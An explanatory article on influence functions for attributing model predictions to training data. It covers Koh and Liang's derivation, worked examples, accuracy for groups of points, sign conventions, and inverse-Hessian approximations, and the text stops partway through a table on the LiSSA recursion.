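# Influence functions for explaining model predictions: Koh and Liang's method and its accuracy for groups of training data

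## The question: which training data produced this prediction?

An influence function is a formula that estimates, without retraining the model, how a model's output would have differed if one of its training examples had been missing. Statisticians worked out the idea around 1970 for small datasets. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to machine learning, where it had seen little use, to trace a single prediction back to the data behind it. Two years later Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested whether the formula still works when many examples are missing at once, such as everything that one hired annotator contributed. On the datasets they tried, the estimates mostly ranked the groups correctly by effect but often got the size of the effect badly wrong.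 Researchers have since extended the method to neural networks and language models, where both its accuracy and its meaning are disputed.

### Models, losses and curvature

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. For example, a spam filter that uses logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, has a parameter called a weight for each word in its vocabulary. It adds up the weights of the words in an email and converts the sum into a probability that the email is spam. Training is the search for good weights using training points, each of which is an example with its right answer, such as an email labeled "spam" or "not spam".

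The loss measures how wrong the model is on one example. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. If the filter gives the correct label a probability of 90%, the loss is about 0.11; if it gives 10%, the loss is about 2.3. With $n$ training points $z_1, \dots, z_n$, and with $\theta$ for the whole list of parameters, training picks

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \left[\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(z_i, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2\right],$$

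where $\ell$ is the loss on one point. The last term is the regularisation, a penalty that grows with the squared size of the parameters. It discourages extreme weights that would fit accidents of the training data, and the number $\lambda$ sets its strength. The whole bracket is the total loss. Koh and colleagues write it as a sum, as above, while Koh and Liang divide by $n$, which leaves the best parameters where they were and only changes the scale of what follows.

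The gradient of a loss is a vector with one slope for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. At the trained parameters $\hat\theta$, the gradient of the total loss is zero, since otherwise some small step would lower the total. The gradient of a single example's loss is usually not zero. Raising the weight for some word might lower the loss on one email and raise it on others, and at $\hat\theta$ these slopes cancel. If we remove an email whose gradient is not zero, the remaining slopes no longer cancel, so the lowest point of the total loss moves.

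How far the lowest point of the loss moves depends on the curvature, which is given by the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. These are the rates at which the slopes change as the parameters move. With a single parameter, $H$ is one number. It is large when the loss forms a steep, narrow valley, where a small disturbance barely shifts the lowest point, and small when the valley is wide and flat, where the same disturbance shifts it a long way. With $p$ parameters, $H$ has $p^2$ entries. Koh and Liang's logistic regression model for recognising handwritten digits has 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian has more than 61 million entries.

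A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. The loss of logistic regression with the penalty above is strictly convex and has exactly one minimum, so "the model trained without this email" refers to a single model. Neural networks have non-convex losses, with many valleys and flat stretches. Two training runs on identical data can end in different places because they started from different random values or took the examples in a different order. Comparing a network trained with an example to one trained without it therefore mixes the effect of the example with the effect of chance. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) list this sensitivity among the theoretical reasons why influence functions may fail on language models.

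### Explaining by the input, explaining by the data

Most methods for explaining a prediction take the trained model as given and look for the parts of the input that mattered. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this feature attribution. Occlusion covers patches of an image with grey squares and records how the prediction changes. Saliency maps mark the pixels that the output is most sensitive to. LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour near a single input, and SHAP uses game theory to average a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

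Suppose the spam filter has thrown out a genuine bill. A feature attribution method might report that the word "invoice" did most of the damage. That is worth knowing, but it leaves open why the filter attaches so much weight to "invoice". Koh and Liang direct their question at this gap, asking how to explain where the model came from. The weights come from the training data, so the explanation has to go back there as well. Data attribution does this by giving each training point a score for its contribution to the output. (A third family, component attribution, scores the model's internal parts, such as neurons or layers.)

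For the lost bill, data attribution might turn up thirty fraudulent invoices and hardly any honest ones in the training set, or three honest invoices that users had marked as spam by mistake. The filter's weights could look the same in both cases, but the first calls for more data and the second for corrected labels. Labeling mistakes are common. According to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), training sets have outgrown people's ability to curate them, and many come from the web with labels supplied by crude rules or non-expert workers. Sindlinger and colleagues add a commercial use, paying people whose work went into a training set.

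### What if this point had been absent?

"Contributed to the prediction" is too vague to compute. Koh and Liang make it precise with a counterfactual: how would the prediction change if the model had never had this training point? Answering requires two models, $\hat\theta$, trained on everything, and $\hat\theta_{-z}$, trained in the same way on everything except the point $z$. It also requires a target function $f$, which turns a model into the one number under study. Often $f$ is the loss on a test point, the example whose prediction wants explaining. Koh and colleagues also use the model's raw prediction on the test point and the loss on the removed points themselves. The actual effect of $z$ is then

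$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta).$$

A positive actual effect means that removing $z$ raises $f$. If $f$ is the loss on a test point, a positive effect means that $z$ helped the model on that point, and a negative effect means that $z$ hurt it. The influence function's estimate of the actual effect is called the predicted effect, or the influence. The actual effect of a group of points is defined the same way, with the whole group left out of the second training run.

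Measuring a document's influence by removing it can give answers that look odd at first. Suppose a thousand nearly identical documents all state the same fact. Removing any one of them hardly changes the model, so each has an actual effect close to zero, although the model might not know the fact if all thousand were removed. Koh and colleagues cite the possibility of such clusters as a reason to expect influence functions to be inaccurate for groups of training data.

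Leave-one-out retraining measures a training point's effect directly by removing the point, training again and comparing the results, but it takes a lot of computation. Koh and Liang's digit model, a plain logistic regression, learned from 55,000 images. If one training run took a minute, retraining without each image in turn would take 38 days. Koh and colleagues did not run their main experiments on MultiNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs, because repeated retraining would have taken too much computation, even though that model was also a logistic regression. Testing every possible group would take far more runs. The smallest dataset in their study has 1,800 points and therefore about 1.6 million possible pairs. Data Shapley, which averages a point's contribution over every possible subset of the training data, involves $2^n$ subsets for $n$ points. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes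 both leave-one-out retraining and Shapley values as requiring a prohibitive amount of computation even for small models.

Retraining the largest models once for every training document is unaffordable. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released, and Poleg estimates in *The price of the frontier* that the cost of the most expensive runs has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. The influence function replaces retraining with a calculation from the gradients and Hessian of the existing model.

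### Roots in statistics

Statisticians had already met this problem on a much smaller scale. Their jackknife estimates the variance and bias of a statistic by leaving out one observation at a time and recomputing. Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum, proposed reducing an observation's weight only slightly instead of setting it to zero. In the limit of ever smaller reductions, the recomputation becomes a derivative. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, used a derivative of this kind to study how far a little extra data at one spot can shift an estimate. The two methods had different motives but are mathematically the same, as Peng, Mentch and Stefanski (2021) explain in *Bias, Consistency, and Alternative Perspectives of the Infinitesimal Jackknife*. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear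 Regression*, instead measured how far the fitted coefficients move when one observation is deleted entirely. For linear regression, a short formula gives this distance for every observation from a single fit. One of Cook's examples has 13 observations and the other has 16, the yearly employment figures for 1947 to 1962. In the second, deleting 1951 moves the coefficients furthest, although 1956 is the clearest outlier, so a search for badly fitted points would have missed the most influential one. Koh and Liang cite a 1980 paper by Cook and Weisberg with 24 observations and 10 parameters as typical of the period. At that size, researchers could often insist on an exact answer. Statisticians of the period also developed the single Newton step, which is related to the influence function and often more accurate, but takes more computation. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy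 of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, trace it to Pregibon in 1981.

### Judging an estimate

To check an influence function, experimenters still have to do some retraining. They remove a limited number of training points or groups, retrain the model after each removal, and compare the predicted effect with the actual effect. Each removal gives one pair of numbers, and papers commonly summarize these pairs in three ways.

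The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line. For actual effects $a_i$ with mean $\bar a$ and predicted effects $b_i$ with mean $\bar b$ it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}.$$

It runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 whenever the pairs lie exactly on a rising line, whatever the slope of that line. The Spearman rank correlation, written $\rho$, first replaces every number by its rank (smallest, second smallest and so on) and then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. It equals 1 whenever the two lists have the same order. The third summary, $R^2$, compares the errors of the estimates with the spread of the actual effects:

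$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}.$$

Perfect estimates score 1. Estimates that do no better than quoting the average actual effect every time score 0, and worse ones go negative.

Suppose an experimenter removes four groups in turn, and each estimate comes out at exactly half the true value. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Actual effect | Predicted effect | Error |
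|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The estimates rank the groups in the correct order, so $\rho = 1$. The pairs lie on a straight line, so the Pearson correlation is also 1. Yet every estimate is off by 50%. The squared errors add up to 30 and the squared deviations of the actual effects from their mean of 5 add up to 20, so $R^2 = 1 - 30/20 = -0.5$. The estimates are completely reliable for choosing which group to inspect first, but not for predicting how much worse the model will get without group D. Many authors also write $R^2$ for the square of the Pearson correlation, which is 1 here, so it is worth checking which version a paper reports.

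Real results can resemble the invented ones. Koh and colleagues found Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99 alongside large absolute and relative errors. Rubinstein and Hopkins write that influence functions often capture the general character of a change but miss its scale.

A high Pearson correlation can also mislead because a single extreme pair can dominate it. If the actual effects are 1, 2, 3 and 100 and the estimates are 3, 2, 1 and 60, the Pearson correlation is 0.999, although the estimates rank the three smaller effects in reverse order. The Spearman correlation is only 0.2. Cook's 1977 paper opens with a similar warning that overall summaries of a regression, such as $R^2$, can give a distorted picture of the data. A scatter plot of the pairs shows both problems, and Koh and Liang, and later Koh and colleagues, plot predicted against actual effects as well as reporting the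 coefficients.

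## The influence function: definition, derivation and a worked example

Removing a training point is equivalent to lowering the weight of its loss from 1 to 0. Koh and Liang compute how fast the trained parameters change as the weight moves away from 1, then extrapolate linearly to 0 to estimate the effect of removing the point. The derivation below uses the summed loss, so a weight of 1 means a point counts once.

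### Deriving the formula

Write $R(\theta)$ for the total loss, including the regularisation. Give one training point $z$ some extra weight $\varepsilon$, and let the new best parameters be

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \left[ R(\theta) + \varepsilon\, \ell(z,\theta) \right].$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$, $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ is the trained model $\hat\theta$. At $\varepsilon = -1$, the extra term cancels the point's own term in $R$, which leaves $\hat\theta_{-z}$, the model trained without $z$. Retraining would find $\hat\theta_{-z}$ directly, whereas the influence function uses only the slope of $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$.

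The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the new parameters satisfy

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\, \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

Let $\Delta = \hat\theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta$ be the change in the parameters, and let $g = \nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$ be the point's gradient at the trained model. When $\Delta$ is small, the gradient at the new parameters is approximately the gradient at the old ones plus the curvature times $\Delta$. Substituting this first-order expansion gives

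$$\left[\nabla R(\hat\theta) + \varepsilon g\right] + \left[H + \varepsilon \nabla^2 \ell(z,\hat\theta)\right]\Delta \approx 0.$$

Two terms now drop out. $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero because $\hat\theta$ minimises the total loss. The term $\varepsilon \nabla^2 \ell(z,\hat\theta)\,\Delta$ multiplies two small quantities, since $\Delta$ shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so for tiny $\varepsilon$ it is negligible next to the others. What remains is $H\Delta \approx -\varepsilon g$, and therefore

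$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}g.$$

Setting $\varepsilon = -1$ gives the estimated change in the parameters after removal, $\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta \approx H^{-1}g$. While $z$ is in the training set, its loss term pushes the parameters in the direction $-g$, which lowers the loss on $z$. Removing $z$ lets them move the other way, and $H^{-1}$ determines how far.

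By the chain rule, a small change in the parameters changes the target function by the gradient of $f$ times that change:

$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} g.$$

The right-hand side is the predicted effect of $z$ on $f$. Its two gradients are easy to compute, but the inverse Hessian takes a lot of computation for any large model, and approximating it is a separate topic.

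The slope is exact. The approximation comes from extrapolating it to $\varepsilon = -1$ and from treating $f$ as linear over the same distance.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that $\hat\theta$ is a true minimum, so that $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$. Each loss must also be twice differentiable in the parameters, and $f$ must be differentiable once. The hinge loss, used in support vector machine classifiers, fails this condition because it has a kink where even the first derivative does not exist. Finally, the Hessian $H$ must be positive definite, which means that the total loss curves upward in every direction. If the loss is completely flat in some direction, $H$ has no inverse and there is no single best model to compare with. If it curves downward in some direction, $\hat\theta$ is not a minimum.

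Logistic regression with a penalty meets these conditions if training reaches the minimum. Its loss never curves downward, and the penalty adds curvature $\lambda$ in every direction, so the curvature is at least $\lambda$ everywhere. Koh and Liang assume strict convexity, which is not quite enough, because a strictly convex function such as $\theta^4$ can have zero curvature at its minimum. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, rule out such cases by assuming strong convexity, then use the implicit function theorem to show that $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ has a derivative at $\varepsilon = 0$. Neural networks usually break several of these assumptions, so the derivation does not establish what the formula estimates for them.

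### A worked example with four numbers

A simple example is a model that consists of a single number $\theta$, fitted to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10. The loss on a data point $x$ is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$, and there is no penalty. The total loss is lowest at the mean, so $\hat\theta = 4$.

The gradient of one point's loss is $\theta - x$. At $\theta = 4$ the four gradients are 3, 2, 1 and −6, and they cancel, as they must at a minimum. Each loss has a second derivative of 1, so $H = 4$. Let the target function be $\theta$ itself, so that $\nabla f = 1$. The predicted effect of removing the 10 is then

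$$1 \times \tfrac14 \times (-6) = -1.5.$$

The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the actual effect is −2. The estimate has the right sign but is too small in magnitude. This model has a simple formula for every fit between the two, $\hat\theta_\varepsilon = (16 + 10\varepsilon)/(4+\varepsilon)$, so the linear estimate can be checked at each value of $\varepsilon$.

| Weight left on the 10 | Best $\theta$ | Straight-line estimate |
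|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 3.846 | 3.85 |
| 0.5 | 3.143 | 3.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.258 | 2.65 |
| 0 | 2 | 2.5 |

The linear approximation has almost no error when a tenth of the point's weight is removed. Most of the error builds up as the last of the weight is removed, because the approximation still uses the curvature of all four points when the 10 no longer contributes its full share.

The choice of $f$ adds another error. Suppose $f$ is the loss on a test point with the value 3. At $\theta = 4$ this loss is 0.5 and its slope is 1, so the predicted effect of removing the 10 is again −1.5, which is impossible because it would make the loss negative. The parameter actually moves from 4 to 2, which is equally far from 3, so the loss is still 0.5 and the actual effect is zero. The slope is correct for a small decrease in $\theta$, which reduces the loss, but the loss reaches its minimum at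 $\theta = 3$ and then rises again.

Different target functions can also rank the training points differently. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on small pictures of clothing and computed the exact change in several target functions after the same small updates. The loss on the test point and a smooth measure of how far the correct class leads the others gave identical rankings, because each is a strictly monotonic function of the other. The raw score of a class gave a markedly different ranking. Two papers may therefore disagree about the most influential point because they chose different functions $f$, even if neither made an error.

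### The formula for logistic regression

Koh and Liang work the formula out for a classifier with two labels, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. The model gives label $y$ the probability $\sigma(y\,\theta^\top x)$, where $x$ is the list of input features and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gradient of the loss on a training point is $-\sigma(-y\,\theta^\top x)\,y\,x$. With the loss on a test point as the target function, the predicted effect of removing a training point becomes

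$$y_{\text{test}}\,y \;\cdot\; \sigma(-y_{\text{test}}\,\hat\theta^\top x_{\text{test}}) \;\cdot\; \sigma(-y\,\hat\theta^\top x) \;\cdot\; x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} x.$$

The first factor is 1 if the two labels agree and −1 if they differ. The second is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label on the test point. It is the same for every training point, so it does not affect their ranking.

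The third factor is the same probability for the training point, so points that the model fits badly have more influence. If the spam filter gives an email's recorded label a probability of 99%, the factor is 0.01. If it gives the recorded label only 10%, perhaps because someone mislabeled the email, the factor is 0.9. When both emails contain the same words, the second has ninety times the influence of the first.

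The last factor compares the two inputs. Without $H^{-1}$ it would be the inner product $x_{\text{test}}^\top x$, an ordinary measure of similarity. If all the training inputs have the same length, the closer one is to the test input, the larger its product. The inverse Hessian adjusts the comparison for how strongly the other training points constrain the parameters in each direction. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of those points to the removal.

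For this model the Hessian is

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma(\hat\theta^\top x_i)\,\sigma(-\hat\theta^\top x_i)\,x_i x_i^\top + \lambda I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each training point adds curvature in the direction of its own input. The amount is largest, a quarter, when the model is undecided between the labels, and falls to about 0.01 when the model is 99% sure. Suppose that a thousand emails contain "invoice" and only two contain "escrow". Moving the weight of "invoice" would raise the loss on many emails, so losing one of them changes little. Only two emails and the penalty hold the weight of "escrow" in place, so losing one of those can move it a long way. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* arrives at the same picture from the other side. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) uses a formula for the change between the fits with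 and without a point, and the change is largest when the point's gradient lies along the flattest directions of the loss.

### Influence compared with similarity

A simpler way to explain a prediction is to show the training points that look most like the test point. Koh and Liang compared this with influence by deleting parts of their formula. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. For a test image of a 7, they plotted the full influence of each training image against its influence computed with part of the formula missing. They found similar patterns for other test images.

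Without the factor for the training point's loss, many images with almost no influence appeared to have a lot. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 seemed to help and every image of a 1 seemed to hurt. This happens because brightness values are never negative, so the inner product of two images can't be negative and only the labels can change the sign. With the full formula, however, many of the harmful images were 7s. Removing both parts left a scaled inner product, which matched the full influence poorly.

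A small invented case shows how a training image with the correct label can hurt. Let images have two pixels, and let the other data give the Hessian

$$H = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \frac13\begin{pmatrix}2 & -1\\ -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The test image is $(1, 0)$, with ink on the first pixel only, and a training image with the same label is $(0.2, 1)$. With the inverse Hessian in between, their product is −0.2, so the training image hurts the prediction, although judging by their plain inner product of 0.2, it should help a little. To fit the training image, the model raises the second pixel's weight. The loss on the other data has three times as much curvature along the sum of the two weights as along their difference, so the first pixel's weight, the only one that affects the test prediction, falls to compensate.

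Koh and Liang's plots show that each part of the formula changes the answer, but they use the full formula as the reference, so they cannot show that it is right. Retraining the model can test that. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, trained a logistic regression on all ten digits and took 100 test images. For each one, they removed the training image with the most helpful influence score, retrained, and measured the test loss. It rose by 0.0106 on average, compared with 0.0048 when they removed the nearest neighbour instead. Both averages have standard errors of roughly 0.0025, so the gap is suggestive but not conclusive. The two methods' lists of the top 1 to 20 training images for each test image overlapped by only 1.3% to 2.7%.

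The same experiments show a drawback of the factor for high loss. Only 2,704 training images ranked as most influential for any of the 10,000 test images, and the model gave these images' labels an average probability of just 0.17. Most were oddities or mistakes that affect the model everywhere. In a test on surnames, a small neural network correctly classified "Vasyukov" as Russian, but the top influences were Russian names that the network had mistaken for Japanese, such as "Bakai". Barshan and colleagues therefore divide the influence by the length of $H^{-1}g$, which is how far the point moves the parameters overall. For "Vasyukov" this brought up names such as "Gasyukov" and "Tsayukov". On the digits, removing the images chosen this way raised the test loss by 0.0084, nearly as much as removing those with the highest undivided influence, while moving the parameters only a tenth as far.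 The divided ranking is probably more useful for explaining a particular prediction, while the original is better for cleaning a dataset.

Li and colleagues point out that similarity also has a counterfactual meaning, though a different one. It measures exactly how the output on the test input would change if the model took one small step that raised its output on the training input, whatever that input's label. A score that ignores labels should be of little use for finding wrong ones, and their test on 45,000 photographs, a fifth of them mislabeled, supports this. The task was to rank the mislabeled photographs first. On a scale from 0 to 1, a random order scored 0.198, similarity between the network's internal representations scored 0.216, and an influence function scored 0.535.

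Influence functions and simpler similarity methods perform more alike on language models. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the published results as conflicting. BM25, a search engine formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query, beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses on others, and plain similarity has matched influence functions at text classification. Sindlinger and colleagues checked whether the top-ranked training sentences contained the grammatical pattern that a test sentence depended on. For reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", all of BM25's top-ranked sentences had the pattern, compared with 30% for the best approximate influence method. BM25 tied with the best influence method on one of the other three patterns and did worse on the remaining two. A method can do well on these tests by finding sentences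 of the right kind, even if removing them would not change the prediction.

### Replacing a point with an altered one

Often the practical question is what would happen if a training point were corrected. Koh and Liang handle this by shifting weight gradually from the point $z$ to its altered version $z'$. Adding $z'$ moves the parameters by about $-H^{-1}g'$, where $g'$ is the gradient of the altered point, and removing $z$ moves them by about $H^{-1}g$. Together the change is

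$$\hat\theta_{z \to z'} - \hat\theta \;\approx\; H^{-1}(g - g').$$

Readers who check this against Koh and Liang's paper will find a stray minus sign in one line there, which their next formula contradicts.

Suppose the 10 in the four-number example was a typing error for 1.0. The old gradient is −6 and the new one is $4 - 1 = 3$, so the predicted change is $(-6-3)/4 = -2.25$. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 1 is 1.75, so the actual change is also −2.25. The estimate is exact here because there are still four points and the curvature has not changed. Replacing the 10 with a 4, which has zero gradient at the trained model, gives −1.5, the same as the predicted effect of removing the 10. In this example, the influence function therefore treats removal as if the point's gradient became zero but its curvature still counted.

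In logistic regression, the gradients for a training point's two possible labels differ by exactly $y\,x$, so the predicted change in the parameters from switching the label is $-y\,H^{-1}x$, which no longer includes the factor for the point's loss. If the filter classifies an email correctly with 99% confidence, switching its label has a hundred times the predicted effect of deleting it. If the filter gives the email's recorded label a probability of only 10%, switching the label has about 1.1 times the predicted effect of deleting the email.

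Because the weight moves gradually while $z$ and $z'$ stay as they are, the alteration itself can be large or discrete, such as a changed word or label. Koh and Liang had not tested this on discrete data. When the inputs are continuous and the change $\delta$ is small, the difference between the gradients is roughly $[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta \ell(z,\hat\theta)]\,\delta$, and the predicted effect on the target function is

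$$-\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta \ell(z,\hat\theta)]\,\delta.$$

This gives the rate at which the loss on a chosen prediction changes with each pixel of a training image, which shows where a tiny edit would increase that loss most.

A recent experiment on language models suggests that altering training examples can matter more than reweighting them. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence scores to select 2.5% of the examples for fine-tuning four models, aiming to change how often the models decline to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting the answers in the same examples shifted the behaviour strongly in either direction, and by more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did. The label calculation above offers one possible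 explanation, since deleting an example that a model already fits changes the model little, while training on a contradictory version can change it a lot. The experiment used the scores only to choose examples, so it does not test the replacement formula.

### Signs and scales in different papers

Papers define influence with different signs and scales, so it is easy to mistake a helpful point for a harmful one. Statisticians usually ask what happens when a point gains weight. In Hampel's textbook definition, as presented in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022), a statistic $T$ depends on a data distribution $F$, and its influence function is the derivative of $T$ as $F$ shifts towards a single point. For the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the influence of the 10 is $10 - 4 = 6$. Koh and Liang also measure the effect of adding weight, as do Luo and colleagues.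 Koh and colleagues switched to measuring the effect of removal, which reverses the sign.

The size of an influence score depends on whether the loss is averaged over the training points. Averaging over $n$ points divides the Hessian by $n$, which multiplies its inverse by $n$, and only some papers then divide the score by $n$. Some also rescale the scores. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, subtract the mean of all the scores and divide by their standard deviation. They also compute the test loss for the model's predicted label, whether or not it is correct. Sindlinger and colleagues scale the gradients to length 1, which makes the score a cosine between −1 and 1.

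The table applies each definition to the 10 in the worked example, with $\theta$ as the target function.

| Source | Change of weight | Score for the 10 | To get the predicted effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | removal | −1.5 | use as it is |
| Bae and colleagues | removal | −1.5 | use as it is |
| Koh and Liang | addition | 6 | multiply by $-1/n$ |
| Luo and colleagues | addition | 6 | multiply by $-1/n$ |
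| Barshan and colleagues | removal | −6 | divide by $n$ |
| Han and colleagues | removal | −1.7 | only the ranking survives |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | removal | −1 | size is lost |

The meaning of a positive score also depends on the target function. When $f$ is a loss and the score measures the effect of removing a point, a positive score means the point is helpful. Luo and colleagues instead use the log probability of the desired answers, which rises as the model improves, and measure the effect of adding weight to a point. The two sign changes cancel, so a positive score still means the point is helpful.

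Reversing the sign works for predicted effects because a straight line has the same slope in both directions, but actual effects are not symmetrical. Adding a second copy of the 10 would raise the mean by 1.2, from 4 to 5.2, while removing the only copy lowers it by 2. In their logistic regression on pictures of clothing, Li and colleagues found that training points ranked differently when each was removed than when each was given extra weight, even when the effects were calculated exactly.

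## Approximating the inverse Hessian

The predicted effect $\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} g$ contains the inverse of the Hessian, which is impractical to compute directly for a large model. Adding up the second derivatives of the loss on all $n$ training points and inverting the sum takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations for a model with $p$ parameters. For Koh and Liang's digit model, with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 images, this is about 3.9 trillion operations, which an ordinary computer can manage. With a billion parameters, the inversion alone would take on the order of $10^{27}$ operations, and the Hessian would fill four exabytes at four bytes per entry.

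### One solve per prediction

The formula only ever uses the inverse multiplied by a vector. This product, the inverse Hessian-vector product, has just $p$ entries, and there are ways to find it without the inverse. How many such products an analysis takes depends on the order of multiplication. Starting with $H^{-1}g$ would mean solving a separate problem for every training point, 55,000 of them for the digit model. Koh and Liang start from the other end. For each test point they compute

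$$s = H^{-1}\nabla f(\hat\theta)$$

once, and the predicted effect of any training point is then the dot product $s^\top g$. This works because $H$ is symmetric. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, count this ordering among the main computational advantages over retraining. If the question concerns a few training points and many test points, the original order is the cheaper one.

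Ranking the whole training set still requires computing the gradient of every training point, which means one pass over the data. This pass takes little compute for a small model, but for a language model it can take more than the rest of the calculation.

### Multiplying by the Hessian

All the methods below that find $s$ step by step rely on being able to multiply $H$ by a vector without writing $H$ down. Pearlmutter (1994), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, showed how. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$:

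$$Hv = \left.\frac{d}{dr}\,\nabla R(\hat\theta + r v)\right|_{r=0}.$$

The two-parameter Hessian from the pixel example has rows $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$. One total loss with this Hessian is $\theta_1^2 + \theta_1\theta_2 + \theta_2^2$, whose gradient is $(2\theta_1 + \theta_2,\ \theta_1 + 2\theta_2)$. Moving a distance $r$ along $v = (1, 0)$ changes the gradient by $(2r, r)$, and dividing this change by $r$ gives $Hv = (2, 1)$.

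Pearlmutter's method computes $Hv$ exactly by differentiating each step of the gradient calculation along $v$. This takes about as much work as one gradient evaluation, or about $p$ operations for a single training point and about $np$ for all of them. The difference between gradients at two nearby points can also be used to approximate $Hv$. Modern machine learning software applies Pearlmutter's method automatically once the user specifies the loss.

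### Conjugate gradients

Going from $v$ to $H^{-1}v$ is harder than going from $v$ to $Hv$, but it is equivalent to finding the bottom of a bowl:

$$H^{-1}v = \arg\min_t \left\{ \tfrac12\, t^\top H t - v^\top t \right\}.$$

The gradient of the expression in brackets is $Ht - v$, which is zero only at the minimum, $t = H^{-1}v$. The conjugate gradient method approaches this minimum in steps, choosing each direction so that a new step does not undo the progress of earlier ones.

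With the same $H$ and $v = (1, 0)$, the conjugate gradient method starts at $t = (0, 0)$. The first step goes along $v$ and stops at the lowest point on that line, $(0.5, 0)$. The gradient there is $(0, 0.5)$, so the steepest way down is along the second axis, and a step that way would end at $(0.5, -0.25)$. The conjugate gradient method instead moves along $(0.25, -0.5)$. The lowest point on that line is $(2/3, -1/3)$, which is exactly $H^{-1}v$.

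In exact arithmetic, the conjugate gradient method needs at most $p$ steps, and Koh and Liang note that far fewer often give a good approximation. But each step requires a Hessian-vector product over the whole training set. Using a random sample of the data at each step would reduce the computation, but the search directions stay conjugate only if every step uses the same Hessian, so sampling noise disrupts them.

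### The stochastic recursion

Koh and Liang's faster alternative comes from Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*. Their algorithm, LiSSA, was a way to train convex models quickly, and Koh and Liang borrowed the part that estimates an inverse. It rests on the geometric series. For a number $a$ between 0 and 2,

$$\frac1a = 1 + (1-a) + (1-a)^2 + (1-a)^3 + \dots$$

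The same series holds for a matrix if its eigenvalues lie in that range. The eigenvalues of a Hessian are its curvatures along a particular set of perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors, in which the matrix simply multiplies by a number. Summing the series for $H^{-1}v$ term by term gives a recursion that starts from $u_0 = v$ and repeats

$$u_j = v + (I - H)\,u_{j-1}.$$

Each step needs one Hessian-vector product. The table runs the recursion for a model with one parameter and $v = 1$.

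| Step | $H = 0.5$ | $H = 2.5$ | $H = 2.5$, rescaled by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 1.875 | −1.625 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 1.938 | 3.438 | 0.388 |
| Correct answer | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

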